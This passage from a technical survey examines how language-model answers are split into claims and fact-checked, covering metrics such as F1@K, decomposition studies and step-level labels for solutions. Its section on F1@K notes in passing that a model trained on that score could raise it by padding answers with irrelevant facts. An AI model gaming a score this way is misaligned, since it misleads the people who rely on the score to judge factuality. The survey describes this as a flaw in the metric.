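| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% |

VeriScore missed almost half of the checkable material. If errors are spread evenly over that material, at most about 56% of them reach the checker. SAFE keeps far more of the errors but also sends the checker a lot of clutter. Claimify does well on all three measures, but its designers also designed the test, and GPT-4o did both the extracting and most of the grading.

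Claimify first removes unverifiable content from each sentence. It then checks whether readers would probably agree on one reading of the sentence, given the question and the surrounding text. If so, it splits the sentence into claims and puts anything it inferred from the context in square brackets. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including the parts that are clear. If it classified the "she" in the Curie passage as ambiguous between the two women, it would discard the last sentence, including the wrong place of death. This avoids a verdict on a claim the chatbot never made, but nobody then checks the sentence unless the system shows the user what it skipped.

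A claim can also lose a condition when it is extracted from the text. Liu and colleagues found that 12.7% of the facts SAFE extracted were incomplete, such as a forecast that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% without the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears. Extraction can also vary between runs. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

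### Turning verdicts into a score

Because precision alone favours very short answers, Wei and colleagues introduced F1@K along with SAFE. It combines precision with a stand-in for recall, since, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, it is usually impossible to list everything an ideal long answer should contain. Someone picks a number *K* of supported claims that a good answer should have. If an answer has *S* supported claims and precision *P*, then

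*R* = *S* ÷ *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*,

F1@K = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

If *K* is 40, an answer with 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45, and an F1@K of 0.60. A shorter answer with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1@K is 0.40. The longer answer scores higher despite its two unsupported claims. If *K* is 10, both answers have full recall, and the shorter one scores higher, with an F1@K of 1.00 compared with 0.95.

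*K* therefore determines how many errors a longer answer can contain and still score well. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *K* as the number of supported facts a user wants, but researchers rarely ask users for this number. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared, which was 32 for one set of factual prompts and 11 for a set of everyday ChatGPT requests. A model's score then depends on how much the other models wrote. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

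Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours long answers. In their 2024 comparison, a newer version of GPT-3.5 scored 43.5 on average and an older one 56.0, which they attribute to the newer version writing about half as many sentences. Longer answers also usually contain more errors. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, precision was 94.5% at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500.

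*K* also counts all facts equally, whether or not they matter to the question. An answer about Curie's discoveries could reach *K* with her addresses, her teachers and the names of her laboratory assistants, and get full recall without mentioning radium. Padding is therefore an obvious way for a model trained on the score to raise it.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) replaces *K* with a list of facts that a language model extracts from retrieved documents. A model then gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance to the question and one for how central it is to the topic. The two ratings combine into a weight, and recall becomes the total weight of the facts the answer covers divided by the total weight of the list. Suppose the list has one fact with weight 1 and three with weight 0.25, and an answer covers only the three minor ones. Plain recall is 75%, but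 weighted recall is 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%. Across the six models tested, answers generally covered the most important facts better than the full list, so plain recall makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. However, a language model assigns the weights, and a user may consider different facts important.

### Pipelines and scores in 2026

Researchers still use VeriScore regularly. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker, and Jafari and colleagues use its method of extracting claims. Amatya and colleagues used it to compare five ways of training models to be more factual, and found that choices within the evaluation changed the scores more than the training did.

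Two of these papers tested the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on biographies. Amatya and colleagues measured its precision at 35%, while Jafari and colleagues measured it at 8%. The biographies were not all of the same people, and the first group checked claims against web search results while the second used Wikipedia. The difference in sources could explain much of the gap, since Amatya and colleagues saw a 20-point drop when they switched to Wikipedia. Readers therefore need to know the evidence source to interpret either figure. The
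 rule for scoring answers that contain no claims looks trivial but can matter even more. One of the five trained models answered many general questions with a single word, which gave VeriScore no claims to extract. Its precision was 10% if those answers counted as zero and 78% if they were left out.

Some checkers use no outside evidence. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that ask a model the same question several times and give a claim a higher score if the other answers also imply it. Scoring single claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. These methods are useful where no good source exists, but they will give a high score to a mistake the model makes every time.

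AI companies also count claims. Using real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing switched on, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error, and its answers had 7.2 correct claims on average. For the older o3 model, the figures were 12.7%, 22.0% and 7.7. Reporting the three numbers separately avoids having to choose a *K*, and shows that errors fell while the average answer lost only half a correct claim. OpenAI has since disclosed less. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported in September 2026 that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, had looked in an OpenAI system card for the method behind its internal hallucination benchmark and found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

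## Does claim-by-claim checking catch more false statements?

In direct comparisons, claim-by-claim checking has not consistently caught more errors than asking the same checker about the whole text. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four facts each and accepted a claim only if a source document supported every fact. GPT-4 did about equally well with and without splitting, while smaller models built for fact-checking sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Splitting also took two to four times as much time and money, so the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

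*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) is more favourable to splitting. It used the method to plan searches for evidence on claims about numbers, and scores on conflicting claims rose by up to 20% in relative terms. But better search results only partly led to better verdicts, probably because the checkers had trouble interpreting numbers. In September 2026, Kekatos and colleagues still called the evidence on splitting mixed.

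### The same texts, whole and in pieces

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to find out why the results disagree. They tested three checkers on four collections of 184 to 400 texts each: claims from Wikipedia (WiCE), political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, short ChatGPT answers (FELM), and Bing Chat answers about five times as long. Two of the checkers, AlignScore and MiniCheck, are specialised models that score how well evidence supports a text. The third, GPT-4o-mini, is a general language model, and they did not use it on the Wikipedia claims.

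GPT-4o-mini also did the splitting, using instructions from FActScore, VeriScore or WiCE. The pipeline searched for evidence on each piece, had the checker score the piece from 0 to 1, and accepted the text if the combined score was above 0.5. For the baseline, the same checker judged the whole text after a single search.

Hu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the supported texts that the checker accepts and the unsupported texts that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Their figures also make it possible to calculate the two shares separately:

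| Texts and checker | Splitting | Unsupported texts caught | False alarms on supported texts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | None | 87% | 27% | 80.0% |
| | FActScore | 89% | 47% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | None | 75% | 62% | 56.8% |
| | VeriScore | 41% | 23% | 59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | None | 52% | 21% | 65.3% |
| | VeriScore | 66% | 31% | 67.3% |
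| | FActScore | 68% | 53% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, splitting lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy by nine points, entirely because of false alarms, although MiniCheck caught slightly more unsupported claims. On the ChatGPT answers, splitting raised balanced accuracy by two points but reduced the share of unsupported answers MiniCheck caught from 75% to 41%, so someone using it to find false statements would have been much better off without splitting. Hu and colleagues count this as a marked improvement because the F1 score rose from 48 to 68, but their F1 measures how well a checker recognises supported texts, and a checker can raise it by accepting more texts, whether or not they are supported.

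The same pattern was more extreme for the Bing Chat answers, which averaged 58 pieces each when split using FActScore's instructions. GPT-4o-mini then caught 82% of the unsupported answers, up from 26%, but accepted only 17% of the supported ones. MiniCheck caught only 14% of the unsupported answers and accepted 87% of the supported ones. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 50%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

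The rule for combining scores may explain why the checkers moved in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Suppose an answer has nine pieces, and the checker gives the eight true ones 0.95 each and the false one 0.20. The harmonic mean is 0.67, so the answer passes. If the false piece gets 0.01 instead, the mean drops to 0.08 and the answer fails. A single score near 0 can therefore fail an answer even when the checker is wrong about that piece. GPT-4o-mini's score is the probability it assigns to its own one-word verdict, and is probably close to 0 or 1 most of the time.

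### Longer and shorter texts

Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula that adds search errors to the risk of losing something in the splitting. If *A* is the checker's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, then

gain = *A*(pieces) × (1 − splitting error) × (1 − search error over all pieces) − *A*(whole) × (1 − search error for one search).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose splitting introduces an error 8% of the time, and search fails 10% of the time over all the pieces but 5% of the time for the whole text. For a weak checker that judges 60% of whole texts and 80% of pieces correctly, splitting raises the formula's result from 0.57 to 0.66. For a strong checker that judges 85% of whole texts and 90% of pieces correctly, splitting lowers it from 0.81 to 0.75. Hu and colleagues did not measure these error rates, so the formula offers an explanation of their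 results, not a prediction.

The formula implies that long texts should benefit more from splitting than short ones. To test this, the researchers lengthened the Wikipedia claims by attaching the sentences that came before them. Without splitting, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy fell from 80.0% on the original claims to 55.5% on the longer texts. Splitting the longer texts raised accuracy by up to one point, whereas splitting the original claims had lowered it. The researchers also cut the ChatGPT answers into short claims, and accuracy fell by one to three points when these were split further, under all three sets of instructions. Both results fit the formula, but the gain on the longer texts is tiny. Those texts also kept their original labels, even though an attached sentence could itself be unsupported.

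In a third test, GPT-4o was instructed to split texts of one to nine combined sentences from Bing Chat answers into a set number of pieces. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine, so the best claim size depends on the text.

In *FactLens*, Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on 733 complex claims. They gave GPT-4o-mini the correct evidence, which ruled out search errors, and rejected a claim if any piece failed. The more pieces a claim had, the more checking them separately outperformed checking the whole claim. For example, one false claim placed a family of freshwater crustaceans in two named groups. The checker accepted the first group and rejected the second, so it reached the right verdict and located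 the error.

### How the splitting goes wrong

Hu and colleagues also read cases in which the checker was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting. They sorted the faults into four categories:

- Lost context. One text said that French authorities cancelled visas and deported people because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The pieces mentioned the cancellations and the deportations but not the alleged cause, so nobody would check it.
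- Ambiguity. A sentence about Robert Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium became "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which doesn't identify the bacterium.
- Over-splitting. An answer about a Russian fighter aircraft began with a disclaimer, and the list of pieces duly included "I am an AI language model".
- Changed meaning. A text claimed that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The splitter wrote that they did not.

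Of these problems, changed meaning most undermines the detection of false statements. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that after a bad split, a checker can judge every piece correctly and still reach the wrong verdict on the original claim. Over-splitting mostly wastes effort.

GPT-4o then checked the rest of the data for these faults, and people agreed with it in 83 of 100 sampled cases. FActScore's instructions, which aim for the smallest possible facts, produced far more over-splitting, while VeriScore's instructions lost more context.

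Revising the splits can repair some of this. When Hu and colleagues had a model review each split against the four categories and revise it, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's instructions and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. On all three collections where they tried this, checking the revised splits beat checking the whole text by 0.1 to 3.0 points. The reviewing model could also leave a text undivided, so part of the improvement may come from splitting less.

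### How one wrong label spreads

Even when a text is split well, combining the verdicts can cause errors. If every claim must pass, one false alarm is enough to reject a true text. Wrongly accepting a false claim matters less when the text contains several, because the checker may still catch another. If the text contains only one false claim, missing it means accepting the whole text.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied claim-by-claim checking with 399 rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news reports that justified the label. One tweet reported that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. There were 150 people on board, so the annotators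 marked the sub-claim about the number of people false and the other three true. The tweet as a whole still counts as true in the dataset because it was an early report that got the main facts right. A rule that accepts a tweet only if all its sub-claims are true would therefore wrongly reject this one, even though each sub-claim was labelled correctly.

Akhter and colleagues instead had a language model, Qwen3-14B, weigh the pieces and decide. They varied whether each sub-claim came with only its own evidence or with all the evidence for the whole rumour, and where the labels came from:

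| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, matched evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, all evidence repeated | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims without labels, matched evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all evidence repeated | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims with Qwen's labels, matched evidence | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with Qwen's labels, all evidence repeated | 0.434 |

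With human labels, splitting helped significantly only when each sub-claim had its own evidence. With matched evidence but no human labels, splitting did slightly worse than not splitting. The best result, an F1 gain of only six points, therefore required people to select the evidence and judge every sub-claim correctly, which is most of a checker's work.

The last row shows how much damage wrong labels can do. Qwen judged whole rumours using the repeated evidence and its own labels, which were often wrong. It did much worse than with no labels, even though its instructions told it to treat the sub-claims as hypotheses to test. With matched evidence, a wrong label appears next to the few sentences that contradict it, so the model has a fair chance of detecting the error. Those sentences are easier to miss in a long block of repeated evidence. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because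 the runs with predicted labels used a smaller test set and varied more.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that a cautious checker, which often answers "unverified", does less harm than one that gives definite but wrong answers. Their evidence is weak. A second model left 35% of sub-claims unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen, but its labels led to almost the same F1 (0.584 with matched evidence and 0.442 with repeated evidence). It also detected only 4% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen detected 31%. These percentages are rough because the test set had only about 21 false sub-claims, but a checker that almost never labels a claim "false" is no use for finding errors. Qwen had the opposite problem, since nearly three quarters of its "false" labels were wrong.

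Splitting did not help on two other datasets, where the model received sub-claims with repeated evidence and no labels. F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 claims about a range of subjects, and from 0.737 to 0.725 on 163 claims about COVID-19. The second drop could be due to chance.

### What better splitting buys

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to split text. They first trained it to imitate the splits of a model about 50 times larger. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it when MiniCheck reached the right verdict from the pieces it produced, and when another model judged those pieces clear, complete and faithful to the text.

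With the trained splitter, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy averaged 71.4% over six test settings. The same small model scored 69.6% with VeriScore's instructions and 64.3% with FActScore's, and the much larger model scored 70.5%. The trained splitter produced about eight pieces per text, versus 23 for FActScore, so it also needed far fewer searches.

A splitting error can lead a checker to reject a correct sentence. One such sentence said that Harrison Ford was born to a former radio actress, Dorothy, and an advertising executive. VeriScore extracted the false claim that Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy, and the checker rejected the sentence. The trained splitter correctly identified Dorothy as his mother.

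Checkers can also miss unsupported answers when the splitter stops too early. Magomere and colleagues compared their trained splitter with the system from *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), which uses the checker's confidence to learn when to split. On the long Bing Chat answers, that system made fewer than two pieces per answer and caught 8% of the unsupported answers. Their splitter made about 31 pieces per answer and caught 50%, but it also wrongly rejected 39% of the supported answers, compared with 6% for the other system.

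These tests compare one way of splitting with another, and Magomere and colleagues did not check the texts whole. Hu and colleagues did, using the same checker, MiniCheck, on the same ChatGPT and Bing Chat answers in a very similar setup. After two years of improvements in splitting, the gain over not splitting was at most a few percentage points. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers was 56.8% without splitting and 56.4% with the trained splitter. On the Bing Chat answers, it was 52.2% without splitting and 55.5% with the trained splitter.

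The benefit also depends on the checker. When Magomere and colleagues replaced MiniCheck with a model not used in training, their trained splitter beat an untrained one in four of the six settings and lost in the other two. Even when the splitter isolates a false claim, the checker sometimes accepts it. One biography said that the footballer Mauro Icardi was on loan from Paris Saint-Germain and the Argentina national team. The splitter isolated the claim about the national team, but MiniCheck accepted it, even though national teams do not loan out players.

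Mitra and colleagues found that the splitting fault that best predicted wrong verdicts was fabrication, where the splitter adds information or corrects the text. GPT-4o and a large Llama model rarely did this, but both often left several facts in one claim. The link with wrong verdicts may not be entirely causal, since a confusing claim is harder both to split and to check.

### Do weaker checkers gain most?

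Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak checkers and tends to hurt strong ones. They cite earlier work on FELM in which checking claim by claim made ChatGPT a more accurate checker and GPT-4 a less accurate one. In their own experiments, splitting raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, usually the weakest checker, in 11 of 12 combinations of text collection and splitting instructions. It raised MiniCheck's in three of 12 and GPT-4o-mini's in three of nine.

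That is decent support, but the benefit depends on which model splits the texts. When Hu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the splitter, AlignScore improved in only six of the 12 combinations. A weak checker with an equally weak splitter may therefore gain nothing. AlignScore also remained poor after splitting, never exceeding 58% balanced accuracy. The results in *MiniCheck* only partly fit the pattern, because GPT-4 gained nothing but the smaller models did not gain reliably either.

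The pattern reverses if the measure is how many unsupported texts the checker catches. With GPT-4o-mini as the splitter, splitting helped AlignScore catch more of them in only five of the 12 combinations. Splitting helped GPT-4o-mini, the stronger checker, catch more in all nine of its combinations, whether GPT-4o-mini or Llama did the splitting, but the checker also raised more false alarms every time. For a user who can easily recheck flagged texts, the stronger checker gained more from splitting.

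Much stronger models can also benefit from checking claim by claim. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, judge answers against a reference, either whole or claim by claim, with equally detailed instructions for each method. On questions about common misconceptions, where the task is mainly to spot a false statement, judging claim by claim was competitive overall and significantly more accurate for two of the four models.

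## How small should a claim be, and how much context does it need?

A smaller claim gives the checker less to judge, but it can lose words that its meaning depends on. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) gives an example from an AI-written biography of the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones. The biography said she wrote for Wesleyan University's newspaper, and the splitter turned this into "She wrote for the school's newspaper." The checker accepted that claim, probably because Hannah-Jones did write for her high school's newspaper. When the claim named her and the university, the checker rejected it.

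Dropping a condition from a correct claim can make it look false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If the splitter keeps only "France has a population of 64.5 million", any source that counts the overseas departments will contradict it.

Decontextualisation puts the missing words back, but the added words can cause trouble too. Wanner and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up biography that calls the film director Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Only the date is wrong, but the sentence's score depends on when the context goes in:

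| Method | Resulting claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | He was an influential 1930s director; he worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director; he was highly influential in directing in the 1930s | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | He is an American filmmaker; he was an influential director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 3 of 4 |

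In the second row, every claim contains the wrong date. In the third, the sentence gets credit for Tarantino's nationality, even though an earlier sentence had already stated it.

### Different checkers, different sizes

Lu, Ziems and colleagues tried to find the best size for each checker in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. They measure size as

atomicity = log₂(number of atomic facts in the claim).

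A claim has atomicity 0 if it contains one fact, 1 if it contains two, and 4 if it contains 16. A fragment such as "String exists", taken from a fact about a poetry collection called *The String*, has atomicity −1.

To get claims of different sizes, they took the facts that people had labelled for FActScore, merged them in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on. A merged claim counted as true only if all its parts were true. They tested three small language models as checkers and measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities a model gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident about single facts, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama about pairs, and a T5 model trained for fact-checking about groups of four. The T5 result hardly matters, though, because that model's confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all sizes.

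Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide when to split. Given the current list of claims, it either has a language model cut a claim in two or leaves the claim alone. The network's reward is the checker's average confidence in the two halves minus its confidence in the original claim. The process repeats until the network leaves every claim alone. The reward uses confidence instead of accuracy because the new claims have no labels, and the two were strongly correlated in the earlier tests (0.88).

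The trained network can produce much coarser claims than usual. Three standard methods split two sentences about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini's retirement into seven to 11 claims, while the network produced two, one per sentence. The network had learned from a checker that worked without evidence and was most confident about claims with four facts.

For claims with two or four facts, the method raised confidence by an average of 0.07 compared with four existing ways of splitting. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on claims from PerplexityAI. On claims from ChatGPT, the paper reports a negligible improvement in accuracy, but averaging its results over the same settings gives a fall of about 0.11.

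A change in strictness could explain both figures. On four-fact claims, several of the older methods scored exactly 0.835 for ChatGPT and 0.392 for PerplexityAI. These identical scores suggest that the checker rejected every claim, and that 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims but only 39.2% of the PerplexityAI claims were false. A splitter that makes fewer pieces gives the checker fewer chances to reject, which helps when most claims are true and hurts when most are false. This fits the tests by Magomere and colleagues, in which the system did poorly at catching unsupported long answers.

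Magomere and colleagues also tested a splitter trained only on whether the checker reaches the right verdict. F1 rose from 67.5 to 70.9 on PerplexityAI texts but fell from 68.6 to 58.9 on ChatGPT answers, where the average number of pieces dropped from 5.1 to 3.8. Their full method, which also rewards clear and complete pieces, scored 73.2 on the PerplexityAI texts and 67.2 on the ChatGPT answers, the latter slightly worse than giving the untrained model instructions.

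### Just enough context

Gunjal and Durrett, in *Molecular Facts*, argue that the right unit is slightly larger than an atomic fact. A molecular fact must meet two criteria. The first, decontextuality, requires the rewritten claim to mean the same on its own as the original did inside the answer. The second, minimality, chooses among the rewrites that meet the first:

best rewrite = the one that the largest number of documents fully support.

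If an answer wrongly says that the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, a claim that gives only her name will look true, because a race walker of the same name won one. Adding "the Swedish footballer" to the claim removes the confusion. Adding her birth date and club would also identify her, but the checker would then have to confirm those details, which many articles about her won't mention.

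To produce such claims, GPT-4 Turbo identifies the subject and assesses whether several people share the name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or birth year, and rewrites the claim using the original answer. Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people with shared names. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label. If the verdict accepted the claim, it also had to be based on the right person's Wikipedia page.

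| Version of the claim | Supported claims judged correctly | Unsupported claims caught | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Rewritten with SAFE's instructions | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Molecular | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Context helped with both kinds of claim, but the checker still accepted most of the unsupported ones. The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, at 76.2% against 74.7% for molecular facts. In a human review of 25 claims, 52% of the molecular rewrites were unambiguous without unnecessary detail, compared with 16% for the simple prompt and 24% for SAFE.

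In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett measured how often unnecessary detail causes wrong rejections. In one example, the atomic claim was that an album came out in 2018, and the rewritten claim described it as "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album". A source that confirmed the year without calling the album a compilation no longer supported the whole claim. For each case like this, a language model wrote an article that supported everything in the original answer except the added fact. The added detail was unnecessary and led to a wrong rejection for 1.7% of claims with SAFE's instructions and 9.6% with the simple prompt. In a biography with 40 claims, that would be about one and four wrong rejections, respectively.

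### Context beside the claim

The checker can also use context without having to verify it. Wanner and colleagues give it the source document, the small claim and a rewritten version that explains what the claim means, and instruct it to judge only the small claim. One model call produces both versions of the claim.

Showing the checker both the small claim and a version rewritten to add context protects a correct claim from a mistake in that context. For example, a splitter produced "He began his wrestling career" from a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The rewritten version added his supposed real name, which actually belongs to another wrestler. The checker rejected the rewritten claim when it saw only that version, but accepted the small claim when it saw both.

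Wanner and colleagues compared the three approaches on biographies from 12 language models and on answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The table shows the average share of claims that the checker accepted:

| What the checker saw | Biographies | Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small claim | 35.9% | 70.4% |
| Rewritten claim | 47.7% | 77.9% |
| Small claim with rewritten claim as context | 51.6% | 90.8% |

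In the biographies, adding the context changed 17% of the verdicts on small claims, with 16.5% going from rejection to acceptance and 0.5% the other way. Many of the original rejections were probably false alarms, since a checker cannot confirm that "she" appeared in several television series without context identifying "she" as Susan Sarandon. Wanner and colleagues report that a human evaluation of a sample supports this explanation.

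A higher acceptance rate does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because the context comes from the answer being checked, so a weak checker may treat it as evidence. The 90.8% figure also looks too high, because some of the reference documents for the Reddit answers were chosen at random.

TriQua splits a claim into a core fact, such as France's population, and separate qualifiers, such as the date and the exclusion of overseas departments. The checker sees them together and marks any part that is wrong. If only the date is wrong, the claim scores two out of three, whereas VeriScore would mark the whole sentence unsupported.

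On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points when Qwen3.5-397B did the checking. VeriScore's differed by 9.0. The improvement is small, and the test favours TriQua somewhat because the human scores also count small facts.

Splitting claims into parts did not help when the claims were short and came with their evidence. Checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 for VeriScore. With a smaller Qwen model, checking whole claims scored 87.6 and TriQua scored 83.5. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger attribute much of the gap to judging individual parts too strictly.

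### Checking against the full claim

A checker can also split a claim, judge its parts, and then return to the original wording. Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested this in *The Warrant Gap* with a rigid split into who, what, when, where, why and how. The checker looks for a passage that supports each part the claim contains. This can fail badly with a short claim such as "Marie Curie died in July 1934", because a passage about someone else's death that month could fill the "when" slot.

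After judging the slots, Dey and Collomosse's system searches for a passage that supports or contradicts the full claim and changes the verdict if it finds one. They also tested ordinary atomic splitting, with and without the full claim as context for each fact.

Besides accuracy, they measured how often an acceptance was justified:

warranted share = accepted claims whose cited evidence implies the claim ÷ all accepted claims.

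A separate model decides whether the evidence implies the claim. These are the results for one checker, Gemma2-9B, on short claims based on Wikipedia (FEVER) and on scientific claims (SciFact):

| Method | FEVER accuracy | FEVER warranted share | SciFact accuracy | SciFact warranted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 88.7% | 49.7% | 76.1% | 40.0% |
| Slots | 61.1% | 50.5% | 68.6% | 40.9% |
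| Slots, then full claim | 78.7% | 59.3% | 77.7% | 44.6% |
| Atomic facts | 93.3% | 68.1% | 73.9% | 52.7% |
| Atomic facts with full claim | 94.4% | 62.2% | 84.0% | 47.4% |

Dey and Collomosse tested three models on four datasets, and the slots reduced accuracy in ten of the 12 combinations. The largest loss was 27.6 points, for Gemma on FEVER. Returning to the full claim recovered 53% of that loss. Atomic splitting never reduced accuracy by more than 7.4 points, probably because it can leave a single-fact claim almost unchanged.

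Showing the full claim alongside each atomic fact led the checker to accept more claims and raised its accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations. But in 11 it lowered the warranted share, which is the share of acceptances that rested on evidence establishing the claim. This matters to a user who relies on the cited passage. The warranted share is a model's estimate and tends to be too low, since the model recognised only 79% of the justified acceptances on claims with human-selected evidence.

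### Choosing a size

A designer can start by leaving a short claim whole if its evidence is already available. For longer texts, the designer has to find the best claim size by testing the actual checker on claims that people have labelled. Those tests should count missed errors and false alarms separately, because Lu and colleagues found that a checker can become more confident while its verdicts get worse.

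Dates and conditions should stay with the fact they limit, preferably marked so that the checker can reject one of them without rejecting the whole claim. Names need only enough detail to rule out other people or things. Any further detail gives the checker more to confirm in the source, and the claim starts to become as hard to check as the sentence it came from. Background that the checker needs only to understand the claim can go beside it, as in DnDScore, but the designer should then test whether the checker accepts more false claims.

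Software can catch some of the information lost in splitting before checking begins. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) test whether every name, date and number in a sentence appears in at least one of its claims. A sentence about Albert Einstein passed this test even though one of its two claims began "He received the Nobel Prize", because his name was in the other claim, about relativity. A second test found the pronoun and put his name back. Tran and colleagues allow a language model only one attempt at further repairs, because it can create a new faulty claim while fixing another.

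All of these experiments used models as checkers. A human checker with little time also has to read the added context. At the average lengths Gunjal and Durrett report, a list of 40 atomic claims has about 300 words, and the molecular version has about 600.

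## What do labels on each step of a solution show?

A process label marks one step of a solution as right or wrong. In the four-step calculation of Marie Curie's age, a labeler would mark her date of birth as right and the second step as wrong, because it gives the wrong year for her chemistry prize. An outcome label marks only the final answer, so it would show that 41 is wrong but not where the mistake was. Researchers use process labels to train process reward models, which score each step of new solutions, and to test how well a checker locates errors.

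### Where a step ends and what makes it wrong

Line breaks usually mark the steps, but models use them inconsistently. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions had many short, logically incomplete steps, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. The model also changed the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

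Annotators also need a definition of a wrong step. Lightman and colleagues used three labels. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. Under these rules, a correct step gets a negative label if it contains a calculation that a reader can't easily verify, so the labels partly measure legibility.

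Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to identify the first major mistake in a solution. This could be a false statement or a step that has to be undone before the right solution is possible, so a true statement that leads to a dead end can count as a mistake.

Labelling often stops at the first error because it is unclear how to label the steps that follow. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling the whole solution up to a given step instead of the step alone. Every portion that extends past the first error contains that error, so the label can change from correct to incorrect only once. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first error to make the comparison with outcome labels fair. For a wrong solution, process labels then add only the location of the first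 error.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One of their models, asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, reached the right answer, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Checking only the final answer would miss this mistake, so they measured both how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

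For each problem the model wrote 96 solutions. Either a majority vote or a trained checker then chose among them:

| How the model learned | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From final answers | Checker trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
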